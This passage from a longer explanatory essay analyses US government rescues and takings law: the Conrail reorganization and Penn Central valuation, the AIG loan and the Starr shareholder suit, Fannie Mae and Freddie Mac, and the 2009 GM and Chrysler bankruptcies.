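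Liquidation would have stopped the trains, but it appealed to creditors. Suppose a railroad owes its old creditors $1.2 billion and could sell its property for $1 billion. It loses $100 million a year and covers the losses with new debts, which rank ahead of the old ones. If it runs for three more years and then closes, the old creditors get $700 million instead of $1 billion. In effect, they have paid $300 million to keep trains running for the factories along the line. The trustee of the New Haven, one of Penn Central's creditors, asked the court to end the reorganization so that a receiver could sell the assets.

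### How the 1973 act moved the railroads

The Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973, which took effect in January 1974, set up a government corporation called the United States Railway Association to decide which lines to keep. Its "final system plan" would take effect unless either house of Congress rejected it within 60 days. Until then, no railroad covered by the act could abandon a line without the association's permission.

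Once the plan took effect, the new Consolidated Rail Corporation (Conrail) would deposit its securities with a Special Court of three federal judges. Within ten days the court had to order the bankrupt railroads to hand over the lines named in the plan, and the act forbade any court to stop the transfer. The Special Court would decide only afterwards whether the railroads had received a fair price. Valuing the property first would have taken years, and the railroads might have stopped running in the meantime.

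The railroads would receive shares in Conrail and up to $500 million in federally guaranteed obligations. If this was too little, the Special Court could order Conrail to issue more securities, or it could enter a judgment against Conrail, but not against the United States. One stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-236* (1974) was to provide federal aid "at the lowest possible cost to the general taxpayer". But shares in a railroad that was likely to lose money were poor payment, and a large judgment against Conrail would have made the shares worth even less.

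Congress approved the plan in November 1975. The GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that the plan provided for up to $2.1 billion of federal investment and forecast a profit by 1979. The Special Court ordered the transfer on March 25, 1976, according to Wisdom (1982), one of its judges. Conrail took over the lines on April 1, with more than 99,000 employees.

### Why the right to sue saved the act

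Creditors and Penn Central's shareholder had challenged the act well before the transfer. They claimed that forcing the railroad to keep running would take their property by eroding it, and that paying for the lines in Conrail shares would be a second taking. The erosion argument had several premises:

1. A company may stop running a railroad if it can continue only at a loss. The Supreme Court had said so in 1920.
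2. A bankrupt railroad must nevertheless bear losses for a reasonable time while the court looks for a workable reorganization.
3. The act could keep Penn Central running for longer than that. The government's lawyers first denied this, but conceded in their reply brief that Congress might reject one plan after another.
4. Losses beyond the reasonable period would use up the creditors' property for the public's benefit, which would be a taking.
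5. The act did not provide enough money to pay for such a taking. Its emergency funds consisted of $85 million in grants and $150 million for maintenance and improvements.
6. The Constitution requires adequate provision for compensation to exist when the government takes the property.

In *Connecticut Gen. Ins. Corp. v. United States Ry. Ass'n* (Aldisert 1974), a district court agreed with creditors that the 1973 act was unconstitutional to the extent that they had no other way to get paid. It forbade the association to send its plan to the Special Court. The government had pointed to the Tucker Act, which lets owners sue the United States in the Court of Claims for compensation the Constitution requires. The court rejected this remedy because it thought Congress had meant to spend only what the 1973 act specified.

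The Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 1974 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan held that the district court should have asked whether Congress meant to withdraw the existing right to sue under the Tucker Act, rather than whether it meant to allow such suits. The 1973 act did not mention the Tucker Act, and Brennan would not treat this omission as a repeal, especially since a repeal would have raised grave doubts about whether the 1973 act was constitutional. Black's doubts in the steel case about payment for illegal seizures did not apply, because Congress had authorized the transfer. Brennan largely followed Friendly (1974), in *In re Penn Central Transportation*, the Special Court's opinion from that September.

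The same remedy resolved the objection to payment in Conrail shares, because the railroads could sue for the difference in cash if the securities turned out to be worth less than the Constitution required. The challengers argued that the act amounted to a compulsory purchase, so the government had to pay the full price in cash. Brennan answered that bankruptcy courts could already make creditors accept securities in a reorganized company, and that Conrail would be "basically a private" enterprise despite the federal appointees on its board.

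Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the Court had given the creditors something Congress had refused them. During the final debate, a congressman asked whether a court could make taxpayers pay the creditors' judgments, and Brock Adams, a principal author of the act, assured him that it could not. Douglas warned that the true price might be "perhaps 10 or 12 billion" dollars.

Douglas's account of what Congress expected is persuasive. Adams later told the justices that Congress had not repealed the Tucker Act, but an answer at oral argument is a weak reason to disregard what he had told the House before it voted. Brennan still had the better legal argument, because Congress cannot avoid a constitutional debt by setting a spending limit. If Congress had clearly barred the suits, it would probably have ended up with no Conrail rather than a cheaper one. The U.S. Supreme Court relied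 on the decision in a later dispute over turning railroad lines into trails, holding that a general wish to save public money does not withdraw the Tucker Act remedy.

### The price of a railroad that loses money

The justices left the valuation to the Special Court. A study for Penn Central's trustees had estimated the company's assets at about $13.6 billion in continued use as a railroad, but only $3.5 billion if sold for other purposes. The first figure is strange because the company lost money every year, and a buyer who wanted profits would have paid little or nothing to run it as it was.

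One of the district judges, John Fullam, suggested that if the public needed the railroad enough to take it, the price might have to reflect the value of an operating network that was already assembled. A government starting from scratch would have had to buy land through dozens of cities and lay thousands of miles of track, so this approach supported a high figure. But compensation normally depends on what the owner loses, and Penn Central's owners had mainly lost the chance to sell the railroad in pieces.

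In 1976 Congress adopted this second approach, giving the railroads "certificates of value" in addition to their Conrail securities. Each certificate's principal would equal the net liquidation value of the railroad's transferred property on April 1, 1976, plus any erosion for which the Constitution required payment. By the end of 1987, the government would pay the principal plus 8 percent interest, compounded annually, minus the value of the Conrail securities. Like the no-aid valuation Britain later applied to failed banks, this approach did not compensate owners for future value that depended on public money.

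Net liquidation value is still hard to estimate. No one had broken up a network of this size, and selling so much rail and land at once would presumably have lowered the price of both. The government initially valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while the company demanded about $12 billion. In *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation*, a memorandum to President Carter, his senior advisers Eizenstat and White (1980) put the government's litigation costs at about $20 million a year. The Justice Department did not expect a final decision until the mid-1980s.

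The department had another reason to settle. By 1980, a certificate that earned only 8 percent and might not be paid until 1987 would have sold for well below face value, so Penn Central could have claimed that the certificates were inadequate compensation and sued for the rest. An immediate cash payment removed that risk. The government also wanted Penn Central's Conrail stock so that it could restructure Conrail without more litigation over value.

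Three days after the memorandum, the parties announced a settlement that valued the property at $1.46 billion as of 1976, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Briefing for President Carter on the Proposed Penn Central Settlement*. This was nearly three times the government's first figure and about an eighth of the company's. With interest to the start of 1981, the total was roughly $2.1 billion. The erosion claim that had nearly defeated the act probably added nothing to the amount. A Special Court ruling in 1977 had made a large award for erosion unlikely, and the Attorney General refused to approve any settlement that paid for it.

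Eizenstat and White also told Carter that Conrail had been "de facto, a nationalized company" since the 1973 act. Brennan's description of it as basically private had depended on Conrail outgrowing its federal debt, after which the shareholders would have gained full voting control.

### Losses until 1980, profits from 1981

Conrail needed much more money than the plan had forecast. By October 1978 it was asking for another $1.3 billion, according to the GAO's *Conrail Faces Continuing Problems* (1978). The federal commitment had grown to $3.3 billion, of which only $645 million remained at the end of 1979. *Conrail's Reduced Capital Program Could Jeopardize the Northeast Rail Freight System* (GAO, 1980) reports these figures and Conrail's plan to cut its investment to stay within that commitment.

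Congress then passed two laws that changed how Conrail could operate. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 gave all railroads more freedom to set prices and drop unprofitable routes. Federal regulation had made both slow and difficult, while trucks took the most valuable freight. The Northeast Rail Service Act of 1981, which applied to Conrail in particular, relieved the company of commuter trains and lifetime job guarantees, made lines easier to abandon, and required workers to accept lower pay. If Conrail could not show by 1983 that it could be profitable, the Department of Transportation would have to start transferring its lines piecemeal to other railroads.

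The following figures, in millions of dollars, come from *Economic Viability of Conrail* (Dayton 1986), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. The last column covers only federal purchases of Conrail's securities.

| Year | Net income | Federal financing |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 (from April) | −246 | 484 |
| 1977 | −412 | 668 |
| 1978 | −430 | 774 |
| 1979 | −221 | 729 |
| 1980 | −244 | 490 |
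| 1981 | 39 | 135 |
| 1982 | 174 | 0 |
| 1983 | 313 | 0 |
| 1984 | 500 | 0 |
| 1985 | 442 | 0 |

The full public cost was about $7.4 billion, or $10.3 billion in 1985 dollars. This included $3.3 billion for Conrail's securities and $2.8 billion for settlements with all the bankrupt estates. Most of the rest went to workers who lost jobs or income and to aid for the railroads before Conrail took over. Douglas was therefore right that the $500 million limit on guaranteed obligations would not cover the price of the lines, though his estimate of $10 billion or more was much too high.

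The Department of Transportation wanted to sell Conrail to another railroad, Norfolk Southern, because it doubted that Conrail could survive alone. Dayton disagreed, projecting that Conrail could meet its obligations for the next ten years even after a severe recession. The Norfolk Southern deal collapsed in 1986, and in March 1987 the government sold its 85 percent stake to the public. The sale, then the largest initial public offering in American history, raised $28 a share, or $1.65 billion before expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987).

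The sale recovered less than a quarter of the public cost, even before adjusting for inflation. It also brought in less than Dayton's central estimate of $2.8 billion, although his range started at $1.2 billion. He had assumed that Conrail would keep the tax benefits of its past losses, but the sale statute treated it as a new corporation for tax purposes, as the table of contents in the U.S. Code (1994) indicates. Norfolk Southern got part of the railroad anyway, after the Surface Transportation Board's *Decision No. 89* (1998) allowed it and its rival CSX to take control of Conrail and divide its assets.

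### Public money, ownership and deregulation

The timing favors deregulation and the labor changes as explanations for the recovery. Conrail had essentially finished its main track repair program by 1980 but still lost $244 million that year. It made a profit in 1981 and stopped needing federal purchases of its securities in 1982. Dayton attributes an important part of the improvement to the Staggers Act and calls the 1981 act the other key element, but he does not estimate how much each contributed. The two laws came too close together to distinguish their effects in the annual accounts.

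Pay cuts probably weren't the main cause of Conrail's profits, although the Heritage Foundation's *Giving Conrail a Green Light* prominently credited them. In 1985 Conrail restored wages to the industry's normal level, backdated to July 1984, and still earned $442 million that year. Part of the profit came from shifting costs to others. Local authorities took over the commuter trains, the federal government paid for labor protection, and Conrail was exempt from state taxes.

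Deregulation would have helped much less in 1976, when Conrail took over railroads that had put off repairs for years and had no obvious private source of money to catch up. Freedom to set prices is of limited use to a railroad whose track is too poor to compete with trucks. The $3.3 billion of federal financing paid for the repairs and kept the trains running until the laws changed, so public money was probably necessary for the recovery, though not sufficient.

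State ownership itself is harder to credit, because the government could have given the same money to a private railroad as grants, and that railroad would have had the same new freedom to set prices. Ownership did make it easier for Congress to threaten to break Conrail up in 1981, which gave managers and unions a strong reason to cut costs. But private ownership had not protected other railroads from the old rules, and two major ones farther west, the Rock Island and the Milwaukee Road, also went bankrupt.

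## Shares as the price of a rescue loan in the case of AIG

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with subsidiaries around the world, asked for help on a Friday in September 2008 and needed the money by the following Tuesday. The bankrupt railroads, by contrast, had kept running during the months Congress spent writing a statute for them. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent AIG up to $85 billion on condition that the government receive 79.9 percent of the company. The statute that allowed the loan did not mention shares, and AIG's shareholders never voted on the deal.

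Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars. Its chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2015), the trial judge's opinion after 37 days of testimony, ruled partly in Starr's favor. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 and declined to endorse the judge's disputed findings, but his opinion quotes internal emails that show in unusual detail how the government designed the deal.

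### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG's insurance subsidiaries were profitable in 2008. Much of the company's trouble came from its Financial Products division, which had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on debt. A bank paid AIG a regular premium, and AIG promised to cover the loss if certain bonds defaulted. Many of these bonds were backed by subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit.

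The contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the bonds fell in price, or if a rating agency downgraded the bonds or AIG itself. Suppose AIG had insured $100 million of bonds and their price fell to $70 million. It might have to hand over $30 million at once, even if every homeowner was still paying.

AIG also lent out securities in return for cash, and by September 2008 it had invested 84 percent of this cash in subprime and other risky mortgages. These investments took about five years on average to pay out, but the borrowers could return AIG's securities and demand their cash within days.

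AIG had raised $20 billion from investors in May, but in the second week of September its share price fell from $22.76 to $12.14. On Friday, September 12, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. The estimate rose to $45 billion on Sunday and at least $75 billion on Monday, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs tried to arrange a private loan but failed, mainly because AIG seemed to need tens of billions more than it was worth.

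### The Federal Reserve's terms

Section 13(3), added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932, allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The company had to provide security and show that it could not borrow enough elsewhere. Early loans included $250,000 to a vegetable grower and $300,000 to a typewriter maker.

On September 16 the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors approved the $85 billion loan to AIG at an interest rate of about 12 percent. AIG would also pay fees, including 8.5 percent on any undrawn money. Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, told AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, that he would lose his job and that the directors had two hours to accept the loan. Eleven of the twelve directors voted to accept.

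The government kept its share of AIG to 79.9 percent for accounting reasons. At 80 percent, the New York Fed would probably have had to put AIG's assets and liabilities on its own books. The Federal Reserve's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, testified that this would have doubled the central bank's balance sheet. The smaller stake made almost no difference to control, since a shareholder with 79.9 percent of the votes wins any ordinary election of directors.

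The government obtained its 79.9 percent stake through new shares, roughly four for every old one, rather than by taking anyone's existing shares.

### A trust and no shareholder vote

The governors had approved warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. They would have carried no votes until the government exercised them, at a cost of about $30 billion (12 billion shares at $2.50 each). New York Stock Exchange rules normally required a shareholder vote before a company issued so many warrants. AIG's audit committee used an exception for companies that might not survive the delay.

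The shareholders could still have blocked the government later from getting all the common shares it needed. AIG had already issued about 3 billion of the 5 billion common shares its charter authorized. The government needed 12 billion, but only about 2 billion were left, and only the common shareholders could vote to raise the limit.

By September 21 the New York Fed's lawyers had replaced the warrants with preferred stock that the government could later convert into common shares, a change the Board of Governors never voted on. The preferred stock carried 79.9 percent of the votes as soon as AIG issued it, and the government paid for it by forgiving $500,000 of AIG's debt. A few days earlier, one of the lawyers had written that "a primary goal" was to avoid a shareholder vote "we don't control".

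Lawyers at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury doubted that either institution could legally hold the stock, so the government put it in a trust for the sole benefit of the Treasury. The New York Fed chose the three trustees, who had all worked for the Federal Reserve System or served on one of its boards. Unlike in the trusteeships defined earlier, the old owners kept the votes on their shares, and the trustees voted the government's new ones. Wheeler considered the trust a formality. It received the stock only in March 2009, after a chief executive recruited by the Treasury had already been running AIG for six months.

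In June 2009, AIG's common shareholders finally got to vote on raising the limit on the number of shares, and they refused. But at the same meeting, shareholders approved a reverse stock split, which turned every 20 issued shares into one without changing the authorized total. That left AIG with about 150 million issued shares and 4.85 billion unissued ones. The government now needed only about 563 million shares to convert its original stake, so it could do so without another vote.

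Starr claimed the government had planned this. Wheeler found instead that the split was meant to keep AIG's share price above $1, the minimum for staying on the exchange, and Prost upheld that finding. Starr itself had voted for the split.

### More money for AIG and full payment for the banks

The $85 billion loan was not enough. AIG reported a loss of $24.5 billion for the third quarter of 2008, and the government provided nearly $100 billion more, bringing peak commitments to a little under $185 billion. AIG never owed that much at one time, partly because it used $40 billion of the new money to repay the Federal Reserve. The $40 billion came from the Treasury's bank rescue fund, which also paid for the later rescue of General Motors. The government also cut the interest rate on the original loan by 5.5 percentage points and gave AIG five years to repay it instead of two.

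In November 2008 the New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane III to end the collateral calls. The company used $30 billion from the New York Fed and $5 billion from AIG to buy bonds with a face value of $62.1 billion from the banks that AIG had insured, and the banks canceled their swaps. The banks also kept the collateral they already held, so in total they received full face value. The New York Fed had told AIG to stop negotiating with the banks, then tried to get discounts itself and failed.

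Critics of the rescue objected that AIG's shareholders had given up four-fifths of their company while banks that had chosen to do business with AIG, such as Goldman Sachs and Société Générale, lost nothing. A 5 percent discount on the banks' claims would have saved about $3.1 billion. But the New York Fed had little bargaining power, because it could hardly threaten the banks with an AIG bankruptcy when it had just lent tens of billions of dollars to prevent one. Creditors are also normally paid before shareholders.

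A stronger complaint is that AIG also released the banks from any claims it might have had against them, including for fraud. Keeping the right to sue would not have forced AIG to find more cash in November 2008.

Other firms also borrowed on much easier terms. On September 29 Morgan Stanley owed the Federal Reserve $97.3 billion at 3 percent or less and had given up no shares, while AIG owed $55 billion at about 12 percent. Wheeler saw no legitimate reason for treating AIG so harshly. But Morgan Stanley was borrowing from a program for primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the New York Fed, and AIG was not one. One of the government's experts also testified that lending to AIG was extremely risky. These differences could justify a higher interest rate, but they do not explain why AIG was the only borrower in the history of section 13(3) to give up shares for a loan.

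The government ended up making a profit, which Wheeler puts at $22.7 billion overall. AIG finished repaying the original loan in January 2011. The Treasury exchanged all its preferred stock for 92.1 percent of the common shares and sold these shares for $51.6 billion between May 2011 and December 2012.

About $17.6 billion of the sale proceeds came from the shares AIG had issued in return for the first loan. Without those shares, the government would have made only about $5 billion, a small return on such large commitments to a company that no private lender would rescue. This supports the government's argument that interest alone would not have compensated it for the risk. It also shows how much the shareholders had at stake in the lawsuit.

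### Starr's argument

An illegal exaction occurs when the government demands property it has no authority to demand, in return for something it is authorized to do. Overcharged taxpayers often bring such claims. Starr, on behalf of itself and about 275,000 other shareholders who had joined the suit, argued that the AIG loan met this definition.

Its argument began with section 13(3) of the statute, which authorized loans at an interest rate that the Board of Governors approved. The section did not mention acquiring the borrower's shares. The argument was that a power to lend did not include a power to demand whatever a desperate borrower might give up, so the government had acted without authority when it required a 79.9 percent stake in the company as part of the price of the loan.

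The government pointed to a clause that made these loans subject to "such limitations, restrictions, and regulations" as the Board might prescribe. It also relied on the incidental powers that reserve banks need to carry on the business of banking. Wheeler rejected both arguments. He reasoned that an incidental power helps an institution do what Congress has authorized but cannot add a separate activity such as owning an insurer. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers had made a similar point on September 17, writing that the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

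Congress learned about the shares quickly, and in October 2008 it required the Federal Reserve to report any warrants or other potential equity it received for a section 13(3) loan. A judge following *Dames & Moore*, in which the Supreme Court treated Congress's inaction as a kind of consent, might see Congress's response as acceptance of the AIG deal. But Congress could have wanted to know about the deals without approving them.

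Starr argued that AIG's directors had no real choice but to consent, because the Federal Reserve was the only lender left and refused to negotiate. The government replied that the directors were independent, had excellent lawyers and rationally preferred the loan to bankruptcy. Courts have disagreed about whether a company that signs to avoid bankruptcy acts freely. Wheeler left the question open because he thought consent was no defense to an illegal exaction. He reasoned that a citizen cannot give officials a power that Congress has withheld.

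If consent did matter, the government would have a stronger case that the directors gave it on September 16 than on September 21. They first agreed to give up 79.9 percent before AIG had borrowed anything from the New York Fed. When they approved the voting preferred stock five days later, AIG already owed the Fed tens of billions of dollars, repayable on demand and by September 23 at the latest. If they had refused the new terms, AIG would have had to find that money within two days.

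Starr argued that the shareholders had lost most of their votes and most of their claim on AIG's future profits, so the government owed them the market value of what it had acquired. According to the law firm Mintz (2017), Starr put that value on appeal at between $24.5 billion and $35.4 billion, or at least the $18.3 billion it said the government had made from selling the stake.

### What the shareholders would have had without the loan

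Wheeler ruled that the government had illegally exacted the shares but awarded no damages. The Federal Reserve (2015) responded that its actions had been legal and the terms "appropriately tough" to protect taxpayers.

Starr's valuation expert took AIG's closing price of $3.31 on September 24, 2008, and multiplied it by 14.7 billion shares, including those the government would get. This valued all of AIG's common stock at $48.6 billion. The old shareholders' 20.1 percent was worth about $9.8 billion, and the government's 79.9 percent about $38.9 billion. The expert subtracted the value of some securities that belonged to other investors to reach the $35.4 billion claim.

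Without the government's loan, the old shareholders would have owned 100 percent of a bankrupt company. Regulators would have seized the insurance subsidiaries to protect policyholders, and shareholders usually get nothing in large American bankruptcies. A financial adviser had told AIG's board that 20 percent of something was better than "100 percent of nothing". Compared with getting nothing in bankruptcy, the rescue made the shareholders $9.8 billion better off. To show any loss, Starr would have had to prove that they would have received more than $9.8 billion after AIG paid its creditors.

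But if the government had made the same loan for interest alone and the market had still valued AIG at $48.6 billion, the old shareholders would have kept all of that value. By this comparison, giving up the shares cost them $38.9 billion. The same two comparisons apply to the ventilator maker in Ohio.

Wheeler chose the first comparison. Under the car dealers' case, courts had to ask what the owner would have had without the government's action, and Wheeler counted the whole rescue as that action. He also thought it unfair to make the government pay for a share price that its own $85 billion loan had propped up. Britain applies the same idea when it values rescued banks as if they had received no government aid.

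Yet the government was very unlikely to do nothing. Geithner, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke had all concluded that an AIG bankruptcy would be catastrophic. If their lawyers had convinced them that morning that they could not take shares, they would probably have lent the money anyway and perhaps charged more interest. It is therefore more realistic to compare the deal with a lawful loan than with no loan.

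Wheeler's measure also fits poorly with an earlier case he relied on. In *Suwannee Steamship* (1960), a shipping company paid the government $20,000 for permission to sell two ships abroad, and the Court of Claims held that officials had no authority to charge for it. The officials could have refused permission, and the company presumably paid because the sale was worth more than $20,000 to it. If the court had compared the company's position with what it would have been without permission, it would have found no loss there either.

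The shareholders were not necessarily owed $35.4 billion, because a lawful loan might have carried a much higher interest rate, and no one knows what the shares would then have been worth. But an award of zero seems too low if officials would have made the loan either way. Wheeler was troubled by his own result, because it apparently let the government ignore the limits in section 13(3) whenever it saved a company from bankruptcy. Justice Black had raised a similar concern about unlawful seizures in the steel case.

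### Who owned the claim

In 2017 the appeals court decided the case without resolving any of this. Prost held that the claim over the shares belonged to AIG and that its shareholders could not bring it themselves. AIG had created new shares and, according to Starr, sold them for too little, but the government had not taken Starr's own shares. When a company sells new shares for too little, every existing share loses value in proportion, and the company can sue to recover the loss.

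Delaware, where AIG is incorporated, makes an exception when a controlling shareholder makes the company issue it too many shares for too little. Starr argued that the government already controlled AIG when its directors approved the final agreement. Prost answered that strong bargaining power is not control. Even a lender who can dictate terms has no duty to look after the borrower's shareholders.

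The answer is convincing for September 16, when the government was still an outsider. It is less convincing for the agreement of September 22, because by then the chief executive chosen by the government was running AIG and a New York Fed official had told its managers that they were going to cooperate. But the government had not chosen any of the directors who approved that agreement except the new chief executive, who also became chairman.

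AIG's directors refused Starr's demand that the company sue, and in 2013 the trial court dismissed the claims Starr had brought on AIG's behalf. On March 26, 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

The appeals court vacated Wheeler's finding of an illegal exaction, so no binding decision settles whether the Federal Reserve could demand shares for a section 13(3) loan. One of the three appeals judges, Evan Wallach, wrote separately that the statute did not prohibit demanding shares. The question is less pressing now because Congress limited section 13(3) in 2010 to lending programs with broad eligibility, so the Federal Reserve can no longer use it to rescue a single company.

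### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

On September 7, 2008, nine days before the AIG loan, the government announced that it had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shareholder-owned companies that Congress had created to support the mortgage market. The Treasury promised them money and received preferred stock and warrants for 79.9 percent of each company's common shares. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute commentary published after Wheeler's ruling, these facts closely matched those of the AIG case, but his theory of illegal exaction set the AIG case apart.

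The main difference from AIG was a statute that Congress had passed in July 2008. It let a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, become conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and take over the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. It also expressly authorized the Treasury to buy their securities, so Starr's argument that the government lacked authority to acquire the shares would have failed. Consent also differed, because the conservator signed the agreements for the companies, so government officials were on both sides.

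In 2012 the Treasury and the conservator replaced the fixed 10 percent dividend that the companies had been paying the Treasury with a requirement to hand over nearly all their profits each quarter. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' claim that the conservator had exceeded its powers. It held that the statute let the conservator act in its own interests and, by extension, the public's, even if this was not best for the companies. The Court also held that the President must be able to dismiss the agency's director freely, but it left lower courts to decide whether the earlier limits on dismissal had harmed the shareholders.

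The Federal Circuit held that shareholders who sued for compensation over the 2012 change had not stated a valid claim for a taking or an illegal exaction, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Owl Creek Asia I, L.P. v. United States*.

AIG's shareholders had a stronger legal complaint than those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but arguably got a better deal. Although the share exchange of January 2011 left them with only about 8 percent of AIG, their shares still carried a full claim on its profits, and the government had sold its stake by the end of 2012. The shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also kept their shares, but the 2012 terms left them with almost no claim on the profits, and the conservatorships lasted more than a decade longer.

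## The state as shareholder in General Motors, Chrysler and Intel

A shareholder controls a company if it has enough votes to choose the board, even if it does not run the business. The U.S. Treasury acquired about 61 percent of General Motors (GM) in July 2009 but tried to use its votes as little as possible. It had used far more power over GM a few months earlier, when it was only a lender.

### From emergency loans to a new GM

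In November 2008 the chief executives of GM and Chrysler asked Congress for emergency loans. Car sales had fallen by more than 37 percent in a year, and banks had all but stopped lending to buyers and dealers. A rescue bill passed the House but failed in the Senate. President George W. Bush then turned to the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress had created that October to rescue financial institutions. The Treasury lent GM $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion, according to papers in a dealers' lawsuit that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2021) refused to rehear.

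In return, each company had to submit a plan by February 2009 showing how it could survive. President Obama's new auto team rejected both plans. It wanted fewer dealers, more fuel-efficient cars and, at GM, a quicker cut in the number of brands. Steven Rattner, who led the team, also asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and Wagoner did. The Treasury then held no voting shares in GM, but GM's board could not resist because the company needed another loan to stay open.

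In *Obama's Announcement on the Auto Industry* (2009), Obama gave GM 60 days to produce a better plan and Chrysler 30 days to agree on a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat. Both companies went bankrupt anyway, Chrysler on April 30 and GM on June 1. GM had debts of $172.8 billion and assets of $82.3 billion, according to The Washington Times (2009).

Both bankruptcies relied on section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with a judge's approval before its creditors have voted on a reorganization plan. At GM, the Treasury provided about $30 billion more to finance the restructuring. A new company set up by the Treasury then bought the brands, factories and contracts it wanted, paying mainly by canceling most of what the old company owed the Treasury. The old company kept the unwanted plants and most of the other debts. The sale closed on July 10,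 less than six weeks after GM filed for bankruptcy.

The Treasury received 60.8 percent of the new GM's common shares and $2.1 billion of preferred stock, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009). Canada and Ontario, which contributed $9.5 billion, according to The New American's *Details of GM Bankruptcy Emerge*, got about 12 percent. The old GM's creditors got 10 percent. Its shareholders got nothing, whereas AIG's shareholders had kept a fifth of their company.

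A trust that pays for retired union members' health care got 17.5 percent. According to the Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet*, the trust would also receive a $2.5 billion note and $6.5 billion of preferred stock, and could choose one director but could not vote its shares.

Control was even less tied to share ownership at Chrysler. The union health trust started with about two-thirds of the new company's shares, Fiat with 20 percent and the Treasury with 9.85 percent. Fiat nevertheless ran the company, and its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, also became Chrysler's.

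### How the Treasury behaved as an owner

Obama said the government would be a "reluctant shareholder" in GM (KPBS, 2009). The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the General Motors Restructuring* (2009) set out the rules it would follow. The government would set its conditions at the start and then leave daily business to the managers. It would vote only on directors and major events such as a merger, put no government employees on the board, and sell its shares as soon as practicable.

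The Treasury still had a good deal of influence under these rules. It chose the new GM's first directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). In December 2009 the new board pushed out Fritz Henderson, Wagoner's successor, and its chairman, Edward Whitacre, took over. The Treasury did not need to order this because it had already replaced most of the directors who had been satisfied with the old management.

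The rules also did not bind Congress. In June 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee responsible for TARP, persuaded GM to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. Later that year Congress gave terminated dealers the right to arbitration, and GM took back hundreds of them.

The Treasury wanted to sell its shares quickly but also to recover as much money as possible, and GAO's *TARP* (2011) describes these goals as competing. By 2010 GM had repaid its remaining $6.7 billion loan and bought back the preferred stock, but the Treasury still had more than 900 million common shares, which it had to sell for an average of about $44 each to break even. In November 2010 it sold about 412 million of them to the public at $33, which left it roughly $4.5 billion short of breaking even on those shares. It sold its last GM shares in December 2013.

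### The cost and the jobs

The auto program paid out $79.7 billion in loans and investments, according to GAO's *Lifetime Cost of TARP*. Ratchet+Wrench's *Auto Bailout costs Taxpayers $9.26 Billion* (2014) reports from Treasury figures that the government got back $70.42 billion, a loss of $9.26 billion. The government lost about $10.5 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put into GM, and over $1 billion on Chrysler. A profit on Ally Financial, formerly GM's lending arm, partly offset these losses.

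In 2013 the Center for Automotive Research in Michigan estimated that the rescue had saved about 1.5 million jobs. On that figure, each job cost taxpayers about $6,000. The estimate assumes that the carmakers would otherwise have closed, and that many suppliers would have closed as a result.

First, it assumes that nobody else would have kept the companies running. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved them, perhaps with less intrusive federal help. That is hard to believe of Chrysler. In 2019, after a five-week trial in the dealers' case, a court found that none of the supposed buyers was both willing and able to buy the company in April 2009, and that without public money it would have gone straight into liquidation. GM was a stronger business, but it needed tens of billions of dollars when private lenders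 had very little to lend.

Second, it assumes that the lost sales would not have created many jobs elsewhere. If Chrysler had closed, some of its customers would have bought Fords or GM trucks built in the United States, and those factories would have hired people. This weakens the case for saving Chrysler more than the case for saving GM. Shared suppliers strengthen the case for a rescue. Ford supported aid for its rivals because a wave of supplier failures could have stopped its own production lines. The number of jobs saved was probably large, but 1.5 million looks like an estimate for a very bad outcome rather than the most likely one.

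### The creditors' objection

Chrysler owed $6.9 billion to senior lenders, who had a claim on nearly all its assets. They received $2 billion, or 29 cents on the dollar. Chrysler also owed about $10 billion in unsecured debt to the union health trust, which received a $4.6 billion note and its shares in the new company. Under bankruptcy law, secured lenders normally get paid out of their collateral before unsecured creditors get anything, so three Indiana state funds that held a small part of the senior debt asked the courts to stop the sale.

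The bankruptcy judge, Arthur Gonzalez, answered that the lenders had received all the cash paid for the old company's assets. The new company provided what the trust received, in return for new terms of work, and depended on government money to do so. Expert evidence put the proceeds of an immediate liquidation at no more than $800 million, so the lenders were better off with the sale. Holders of more than 90 percent of the senior debt had also agreed to the sale, and their contract let them bind the rest.

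Critics replied that some of the largest lenders were banks that had taken TARP money and might not have wanted to fight the Treasury. They also complained that the bidding rules favored anyone who accepted the union's terms, so the sale did not properly test whether the assets would fetch more than $2 billion. Both complaints are fair, and they make the lenders' consent and the sale price less reliable evidence. But they don't show that the lenders lost anything, since nobody made a better offer. Most of the value that went to the trust would not have existed without the public loans.

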